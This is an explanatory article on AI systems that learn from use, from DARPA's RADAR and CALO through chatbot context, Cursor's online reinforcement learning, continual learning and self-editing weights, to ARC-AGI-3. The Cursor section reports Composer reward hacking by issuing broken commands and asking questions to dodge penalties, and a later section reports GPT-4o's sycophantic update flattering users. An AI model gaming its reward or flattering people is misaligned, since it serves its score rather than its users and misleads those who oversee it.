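Most of the gain from learning came from better schedules and from publishing them to the website in one batch, which RADAR had learned to do from examples. But only 28% of people using RADAR with learning wrote a briefing, compared with 56% of those using it without learning. Participants found both versions of RADAR harder to use than conventional tools, although RADAR's users were more positive in later tests.

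In the third year, people using RADAR with learning did much better than people with a human assistant. Such direct comparisons between a learning system and a person are rare. However, the assistants were ten members of the research team, each paired at random with a stranger for two hours, and a secretary who has worked for the same manager for years would be much harder to beat. People using RADAR without learning also did slightly better than those with an assistant, so some of the advantage came from ordinary software that could optimise a schedule faster than two people.

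### Switching the learning off

Suppose a manager using a software assistant takes 40 minutes to rearrange a meeting in her first week and 20 minutes in her fourth. The software may have learned her habits, but she may also have become better at using it, the engineers may have fixed a bug, or the second meeting may have been easier to rearrange. Anyone who relies on a before-and-after demonstration attributes the whole improvement to machine learning.

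RADAR's test removes most of these explanations. Both RADAR groups were newcomers with the same instruction, the same crisis and two hours to work, but only one group's software had learned anything. In the third year, the group using RADAR with learning scored 0.296 points higher than the group using conventional tools. Learning contributed 0.171 points of that gain, or 58%, and RADAR's other software contributed the rest. If the test had left out the group using RADAR without learning, the whole gain would have been credited to learning.

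The comparison showed that what RADAR learned was useful, and that people with little knowledge of machine learning could teach it. It can't show that learning was the best way to get the knowledge into the system, because the researchers didn't compare learning with entering the facts by hand. Without learning, RADAR's optimiser had to use default ranges for many facts about rooms and events. If a clerk had spent an afternoon entering the real values, the rules of the test would have let both versions use them, and the gap between the two might have been smaller.

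The test also provides little evidence about long-term use. Participants benefited from training that other people had done during simulated use, and they left after two hours. Because the test compared a trained system with an untrained one, it couldn't show how many weeks of corrections a real manager would have to make before RADAR became worth having, or whether it would still be useful when her job changed. Freed and colleagues thought the biggest unknown was perhaps whether users would put up with poor help while the system was learning.

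CALO's evaluators came to a similar view of their own work. Yorke-Smith writes that they had concentrated almost entirely on the technology and had tested it in controlled conditions meant to resemble real life. In retrospect, they thought they had paid too little attention to whether CALO was useful and easy to use. They also concluded that researchers need to test a system in real use whenever a laboratory can't reproduce the things that affect how people behave, and that such tests cost much more because the software has to be good enough for people to rely on. *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) had already described the difficulty of collecting enough data without a fully working system. An assistant that learns from use needs users in order to become good, but it has to be fairly good already to keep them.

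### What went into Siri

Parts of PAL reached users in the US military. DARPA reports that the Army built some of them into its Command Post of the Future, which combines several streams of data in one display. The Navy adopted RADAR's message-sorting technology for maintenance reports on its F/A-18 aircraft.

The best-known descendant is Siri. SRI created it by drawing on its work on virtual personal assistants, and spun it out as a company in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone 4S the following year. The idea of an assistant that carries out spoken requests survived, but SRI, in its history, doesn't credit Siri with any of CALO's methods for learning from the user. DARPA's director later placed Siri in the second wave, whose systems the agency describes as not adapting to changing conditions. This suggests that learning from the user, the ability that had made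 CALO "cognitive", was not a large part of what Apple bought.

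## Chatbots with fixed weights: what they can learn in a conversation

CALO's evaluators gave it a week of use before testing what it had learned. A chatbot can apply a rule its user explained a few seconds ago, although its weights don't change.

### How a model produces an answer

The chatbot's software splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, as recommenders do with films. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The weights determine how much each earlier token contributes.

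After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next one. Producing a 300-token answer means running the model 300 times.

None of these steps changes a weight. In training, the program would next compare the prediction with the correct token and adjust the weights. A user's question comes with no correct answer, and the chatbot's software omits that step. For each conversation, the model also computes a huge number of temporary values that depend on what the user wrote, but the software eventually discards them.

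### A rule from three examples

Suppose a café owner invents a code for orders. She tells a chatbot that a large tea is T3, a small coffee is C1 and a medium tea is T2, and asks for the code for a large coffee. The answer, C3, isn't among her examples. To produce it, the model has to take the letter from the coffee example and the number from the large tea example.

Attention makes this possible by letting the vectors for "large coffee" include information from both examples. Suppose the candidates for the first token are C, T and L, with scores of 6, 3 and 2. The model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives C a probability of 94%, T about 5% and L just under 2%. Without her examples, L might have scored highest, since "LC" is a natural abbreviation. The examples changed the scores because they were part of the input,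 and the model's weights would be the same with or without them.

In a new conversation the next morning, the model can only guess the code unless she pastes in her examples or a saved note, such as "first letter of the drink, then 1 for small, 2 for medium, 3 for large". But the note gives only one possible reading of the examples. Under that reading, when she adds cocoa to the menu, a large cocoa is also C3. A new waiter who learned the code from the same three orders could make the same mistake.

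### Notes and documents as memory

A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, and its context window is the maximum length of that text, often hundreds of thousands of tokens in current models. *Continual Learning*, an essay on what AI systems still lack, gives the example of a programmer working with a large collection of code. Once the code exceeds the window, the model loses some of the information.

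Information can outlast a conversation if the user, or software acting on the model's output, saves a short note to a file and adds it to later conversations. This works well for the café code, but a person or program has to decide what is worth saving, and a wrong or outdated note will keep influencing answers until someone deletes it.

Retrieval suits document collections too large to paste into a conversation. The software divides the documents into passages and computes a vector for each one. When a user asks a question, the software computes a vector for it, finds the passages whose vectors match it best, and adds them to the context. YouTube's candidate stage finds videos for a viewer in a similar way. Retrieval fails when the useful passage doesn't resemble the question. If someone asks why the Leeds order was late, the search may miss a report in which the driver wrote only that the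 van broke down near Wakefield.

| Method | What it keeps | How much it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The full text of the current conversation | Up to the context window | Long conversations overflow, and a new one starts empty |
| Saved notes | Selected facts, rules and preferences | A file of any size, though only the notes put back into the context have any effect | Missing, wrong or outdated notes |
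| Retrieval | Documents in their original wording | Potentially millions of documents, a few passages at a time | The search misses the passage that matters |

The essay separates this kind of memory from continual learning, because a system can store its experiences without improving its skills. A home robot, for example, needs only memory to know which plants it watered last week. But the boundary is less sharp than the essay suggests, because saved notes can also contain lessons from experience. A model could read a month of watering records, notice that the plants by the radiator dry out faster, and save that as a rule for next month. Notes are much less useful for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as judging from a customer's tone when to stop selling.

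### How well models learn from what they read

The café code is so simple that it can't show whether a model is learning a rule or recognising a familiar type of puzzle. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *CL-bench*, from material that could not have been in the models' training data. Experts wrote 500 contexts, which included invented rule systems, unfamiliar procedures and experimental data from which a law had to be worked out. They also wrote 1,899 tasks based on these contexts and 31,607 criteria for marking the answers. The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved under 1%, so nearly all of its successes depended on information in the contexts.

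The scoring was strict because an answer had to meet every criterion, and each task had about 17. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would solve only about 24% of the tasks, if its errors were independent. The low scores therefore don't show that the models learned almost nothing from the contexts, but they are a reason to check the results when giving a model a new rulebook, at least with the models of late 2025.

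### The claim that language models only match patterns

The AI researcher François Chollet argues for this claim in detail in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He compares a model to a database that is frozen after training. A question retrieves knowledge and small text-processing programs that the model memorised, and the model can blend these but can't write a new program for a new situation. On this view, the café owner's rule would work because codes made of letters and numbers are common on the internet.

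If Chollet is right, a model should be unable to solve a problem that has no direct equivalent in its training data, however simple the problem is. It should also stumble over small changes to familiar problems. For months after its release, he writes, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of the trick question with one kilo of each. A model should sometimes make mistakes in exact procedures such as long addition. Making models bigger shouldn't fix any of these failures.

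The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a more cautious claim. The trade magazine R&D World quotes him as saying that models "can often have problems" when people use them for kinds of things they weren't trained on. His claim implies uneven performance rather than the failure that Chollet's claim implies.

Two studies from Apple became the standard evidence for the claim. People still cite them, although companies have long since replaced the models that the studies tested.

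*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The paper also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, lost about 17 points.

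Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinidis replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance could explain much of the variation between versions. A model that gets 90% of such questions right will typically vary by about three points from one set of 100 to the next, so chance alone could produce scores of 86 and 93. Some versions also had larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. Neither point explains the drop in scores on questions with an irrelevant number, such as the one about kiwis. Schoolchildren also tend to use every number in a word problem, but the size of the drop was good evidence that the models of 2024 often followed the usual form of a question instead of working out what it asked.

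*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers supplied the method.

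However, a model must be very reliable to get a perfect score on a long puzzle. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has an 88% chance of finishing seven discs (127 moves) without an error, a 36% chance with ten (1,023 moves) and practically none with 15 (32,767 moves). Its score would collapse on longer puzzles even if it used the correct method. Alex Lawsen, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), added that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, rather than a list of moves, they wrote one.

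These objections invalidate the most dramatic result but not a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The difference can't be due to length and is probably due to familiarity, since the Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming textbooks.

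### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics can be a harder test of the claim, since a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is only a partial test of this kind, because the people who wrote the problems knew the answers. The best model solved about 5% of the original problems in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

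Open problems are better evidence, and the mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved his unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes this as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In other cases people did more of the work. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026) credits two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, with resolving a $1,000 Erdős problem. They used ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

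The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a smooth flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that if the proof survived further scrutiny, it would be by far the most important from an AI model to date.

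About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Each was a copy of an unreleased model that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Together they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. OpenAI's staff used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and put them into the prompts of others. This is learning through context and notes, although the weights also changed partway through, when OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

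The agents had earlier work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a carefully shaped push could make a fluid break down, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI tools to extend that work to the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Buckmaster believes OpenAI had a tip about their approach. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the training data may have been more relevant to the problem than it seems.

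#### What the computer check covers

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The code compiled, and mathematicians widely accept the theorem on that basis, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They have learned little from the 166-page paper, which several found almost unreadable.

The Lean proof also differed from the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can happen with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted even though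 the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code requires five, which makes the Lean result weaker. They say the Lean check can't show that the paper is correct, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

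Official recognition will take longer. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the prize requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, followed by a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several programs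 had separately checked the logic.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the result. They collaborated, but Alpöge can't have supplied the parts he can't explain.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when they posted the result. OpenAI has announced a proof about another of Clay's problems, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it is keeping all 1,147 pages private while a committee examines them. These two claims add little to the case until outsiders can check them.

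### Which predictions have failed

At least in mathematics, the prediction that a model will be unable to solve a problem without a direct equivalent in its training data has proved wrong. The data did contain related methods, and in the Navier–Stokes case some of these came close to the goal, but mathematicians also build proofs from related methods. If "pattern" also covered the ability to choose, adapt and combine methods until they yield a new theorem, human mathematicians would be pattern matchers too, and the label would no longer imply that a model must fail at anything.

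Chollet's argument that a model with fixed weights can only retrieve, like a frozen database, fails for the same reason. A model that writes down a partial result and reads it back has a new input, so it can build on its own work for days without any change to its weights.

His prediction about exact procedures is harder to judge. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a valid proof may be the one success among thousands of failures. Rejecting bad arguments doesn't produce a good one, though, and OpenAI's agents had their proof before the Lean work began. Still, because the paper and the code differ, the Lean check can't show that every step of the agents' written argument was right. These results show that a system of models, notes and checking software can produce a very long exact argument, but not that one model can do so reliably on its own.

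They also don't settle whether size alone would have been enough. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how its new model differs from earlier ones, except to say that it is much more capable.

Marcus's milder prediction has held up better. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agrees that the technology is "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks and poor at some basic ones. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check an answer that no person understands, while medicine has no such check. Unfamiliar games test more directly how a model copes with novelty, because the player has to work out the rules by playing.

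## Language models retrained from their own use

A chatbot's weights normally stay the same between releases. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also has a language model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change to the code, but in 2025 it was releasing new versions of Tab throughout the day, each trained on how users had reacted to the one before.

### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor's Tab model makes a prediction whenever users type a character or move the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. If the program shows a suggestion, the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key or keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on these reactions by giving each outcome a score, called a reward. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

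A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. If the chance is only 10%, the average is −0.15, and showing nothing is better. The break-even point is 25%, and Cursor can move it by changing the rewards.

The training program then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Cursor's approach needs fresh data after each adjustment, because the rewards show how people reacted to the old model's suggestions and the adjusted model will make different ones. Cursor therefore releases the adjusted model, collects reactions and repeats the process. In September 2025, one round took an hour and a half to two hours.

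Cursor changed the model itself to deal with unwanted suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, seems to have added a separate filter in 2022 instead. The filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

The company reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If users had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept 38.4% of them, which is still about 30. The benefit was therefore almost entirely fewer interruptions. Jain doesn't compare the new model with an otherwise identical one that wasn't trained on users' reactions, as RADAR's researchers did with their assistant, so we can't tell how much of the change came from learning.

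### The same loop for a coding agent

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, since an update can make a model worse in unexpected ways, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. Each round takes about five hours.

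Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of the model to different users. With the updated model, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. These figures also come from the company, and the first two improvements are small.

A reward only approximates what users want, so a model can learn to earn rewards without doing what users want, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer sometimes issued broken commands, and Cursor at first left those examples out of the training data. Because broken commands never earned a negative reward, training made Composer more likely to issue one when it was going to fail the task anyway. In another case, Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of editing. It edited less often until Cursor noticed and changed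 the reward.

Composer also gets a lot of training before anyone uses it. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that Cursor started with an open model called Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it.

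Cursor can collect feedback unusually easily because it owns the editor and can record whether someone pressed a key. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the more common situation, in which the company that trains a model can't see the systems where customers use it. The feedback there is usually text, such as an error message, but ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number.

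*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to train language models on users' replies. If a user replies "No, I meant the French version", the model can often produce a better answer after reading that reply. The method trains the model to give the better answer without needing the reply. Training on real chatbot conversations in this way improved scores on standard tests of following instructions without reducing other abilities.

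### What people mean by continual learning

Cursor updates one model that all its users share, just as ByteDance's Monolith updates a shared recommender. If thousands of programmers reject a certain kind of suggestion, the model offers it less often to everyone, including the few who liked it.

A company can also retrain a model for one customer. Google lets businesses adapt its Gemini models, and Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A law firm's version might learn how the partners like their contracts laid out. A person still has to choose the training data and decide when the new version is ready.

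The popular idea of a "cognitive" system is closer to a single running copy that learns by itself. A copy in one firm's accounts department might find that a supplier always gets the tax wrong, change its own weights and catch the error next time. A copy at another firm would learn other things, and the two would gradually become different models.

In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said a system that learns continually would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and learn without overwriting what it already knew. When Transformer published the article in early 2026, nobody had demonstrated such a system. Some researchers think AGI is impossible without continual learning.

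### How new training erases old skills

Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times with a model that has two weights, one for minutes per kilometre and one for minutes per parcel. The firm trains it on suburban deliveries, which typically involve one parcel, cover 3 km and take 14 minutes. Training settles on 4 minutes per kilometre and 2 per parcel, which gives the right answer for a typical delivery (3 × 4 + 2 = 14).

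The firm then expands into the city centre. A typical delivery there is one parcel over 1 km, but it takes 10 minutes because the courier has to find the right flat. The model predicts 6 minutes. Training on city deliveries alone raises both weights by the same amount, to 6 and 4, and the prediction becomes 10. But the model now predicts 22 minutes for the suburban delivery, which still takes 14.

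The model could have handled both jobs with two weights. At 2 minutes per kilometre and 8 per parcel, it would predict 14 minutes in the suburbs and 10 in the city. It lost its ability to predict suburban times because the new training ignored errors in those predictions. Catastrophic forgetting in language models works the same way, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger models.

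The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the courier firm trains on suburban and city deliveries in turn, the weights move towards 2 and 8. However, the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Another remedy is to freeze the old weights and train a few new ones. The courier firm could keep its weights of 4 and 2 and add 4 minutes to every city delivery, which would also give 14 and 10. A popular version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA keeps that table frozen and adds the product of two smaller tables, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together, the smaller tables have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the number in the large one.

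LoRA is convenient for customers' own versions of a model because removing the extra weights restores the original. It works less well for big changes. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and says that turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

### Fast and slow memory

The brain seems to avoid sudden forgetting by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes gradually. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, describe Google's attempt at something similar, a network with several blocks of weights that update at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (2025), the full paper, argues that when an update erases something from a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can pass it back.

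To test this, Google's researchers adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3 and gave them material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The models then translated phrases from both into English. An ordinary model did far worse than when it was given each language separately. A version with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well on the two languages as the ordinary model had when it was given them separately.

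The researchers also trained a new model called Hope, which combines these memory blocks with a replacement for attention. Hope scored 29.4% on a test of extracting scattered facts from a text of about 4,000 tokens, while a transformer, the standard design for language models, scored 79.4%. A variant of Hope that kept attention scored 80.2%, so Hope's lower score came from replacing attention, not from the memory blocks.

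Liu told Transformer that the method is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that it would be enough for continual learning. The translation test is encouraging, but people chose the material and its order, and the test covered only two languages, which is very little for a system that is supposed to keep learning for years.

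### Training on self-written notes

Besides forgetting, a model may learn very little from new text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a small open model correctly answered 32.7% of questions about passages it couldn't see. Training it on each passage raised this only to 33.5%.

Their system, SEAL, has the model write out what follows from the passage, then trains it on both the passage and those notes. If a passage said that a bridge opened in 1932, the model might note that nobody could have driven across it in 1930. Training with these notes raised accuracy to 39.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to favour notes that led to better answers, and accuracy reached 47.0%. Training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

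Learning to write good notes takes a lot of computing time. To test each set of notes, SEAL must train a copy of the model on it and evaluate that copy, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round used 50 passages with five sets of notes each, or 250 trials, which would take two to three hours if run one at a time. The method also needs questions with known answers, which an employee who gives an assistant a new company handbook usually won't supply.

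When Zweiger and colleagues updated SEAL's model on one passage after another, it also showed forgetting, with performance on earlier passages gradually declining. This happened even though SEAL makes its updates with LoRA, which trains few weights. LoRA therefore gives only limited protection against forgetting when a model is updated many times. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that measures forgetting after each update and rejects or shrinks the update if necessary.

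### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint from November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues let a model change its own weights without any training. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace where it could write code to read and alter its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test its edits. When the model was ready to submit an edit, separate software tested it on 256 problems that the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to go ahead.

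Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best of eight sessions, by 4.0 points in another, and by 0.5 points in a third. The 0.5-point gain could easily be chance. In the other five sessions, the model either withdrew its edit or never found one worth keeping.

The best edit probably helped by letting the model finish more of its answers, not by adding mathematical knowledge. Many of the original model's answers never finished, and some repeated the same sentence until they reached the length limit. The edit raised one setting by 0.5 in each of 48 layers, which, according to the model, made those layers lose old information faster. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a large enough drop to explain the whole gain.

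Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions "the model in use only gets better", as its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 61.3% and then to 63.8%. But each session began from the original weights and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not accumulate. The steady rise was partly luck, because the software compared every edit with the original model rather than the one in use. If the best edit had come earlier, a later one could have replaced it and lowered accuracy to 61.3%. The check on the 256 problems wouldn't have identified the best edit either, because it showed a gain of 2.5 points for that edit and 6.6 for the second-best.

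Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion made random changes that broke them. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, although each smaller model had only one session to edit its own weights.

Earlier that month, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators had reported that GPT-6 Astra could repair a fault in a far smaller model by editing its weights. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included experiments in which people did the same. Qwen's edits may also rely on methods it learned from people's work, though that wouldn't make them less useful.

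### Why developers hold back

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to be offensive in 2016, is still the obvious warning. Transformer says that if every piece of feedback changed a current model's weights, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

The danger depends partly on how many people share the model. If 500 hostile users each send 20 messages a day to a shared model that learns from 10 million messages a day, they supply 0.1% of its training data. If five of them send the same number each to a single copy that learns from 200 messages a day, they supply half. A shared model is safer in this respect, though a coordinated group could dominate a subject that few others ask about.

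Feedback can do harm even when no users are hostile. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Unlike a system that learns during conversations, GPT-4o had fixed weights while people used it, and OpenAI had tested the new version before releasing it.

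One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8, but if it counts for half, the flattering answer does, 7 to 6.5.

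OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users responded well in A/B tests, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A/B tests were a poor way to find this fault, since people often like flattery when they first get it. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a passage on his blog in which OpenAI also said it believed that several changes had caused trouble in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone.

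Safety testing is even harder when a model keeps changing, because each test examines one set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in 2026 that if models go on learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a two-week safety evaluation would finish about 67 versions behind.

Developers can run quick automatic tests on every version, but these can miss a slow decline. Suppose a test can't detect a drop of less than half a percentage point, and developers compare each version only with the one before. After 20 updates, the model could be almost 10 points worse without failing a test. Comparing every version with the same early version would reveal the drop, if the test measures the ability that is declining.

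Fan and colleagues want people to evaluate every self-edited model for safety and approve it before use. That is feasible for one shared model, but much harder for a million copies that each learn something different every day. OpenAI could undo a mistake by putting everyone back on the previous GPT-4o, but rolling back an assistant that had spent a year learning one firm's business might erase much of what it had learned.

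## ARC-AGI-3: general intelligence measured as speed of learning

An assistant that remembers a year of work at one firm may still have learned it slowly. In popular accounts, AGI must also learn quickly. François Chollet, who compares language models to a frozen database, goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, tests this by giving AI systems video games without instructions. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%, and by November several had scored above 97%.

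### Having a skill and acquiring one

A chess computer can owe its skill entirely to built-in knowledge or long practice, so skill alone doesn't show that a system learns well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from anything it has met.

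Suppose Ana and Ben each practise for ten hours on an unfamiliar keyboard and end up typing 40 words a minute. They have the same skill, but if Ben had already spent years on a similar keyboard, Ana learned more efficiently. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses learning efficiency as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that went into it. This ratio can take any value, so general intelligence becomes a matter of degree.

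ARC Prize sets its threshold for AGI at human level. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as a system that can learn anything a person can, with no more experience than a person would need. Of the usual definitions, this comes closest to the popular idea of a machine as agile as a person. Neither the ISO/IEC standard nor Pennachin and Goertzel's list of abilities specifies how fast an AGI must learn.

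Under this definition, a surgeon with 30 years of experience who is now slow to learn new techniques would count as less intelligent than her quickest student, though most patients would still choose her. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

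### What the player sees and does

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game gives her only some of the possible controls, which are five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. She might press one, see a block slide left, and guess that the block belongs in a gap of the same shape. The game waits for her next move, so quick reflexes don't help.

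Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels combine what she has learned.

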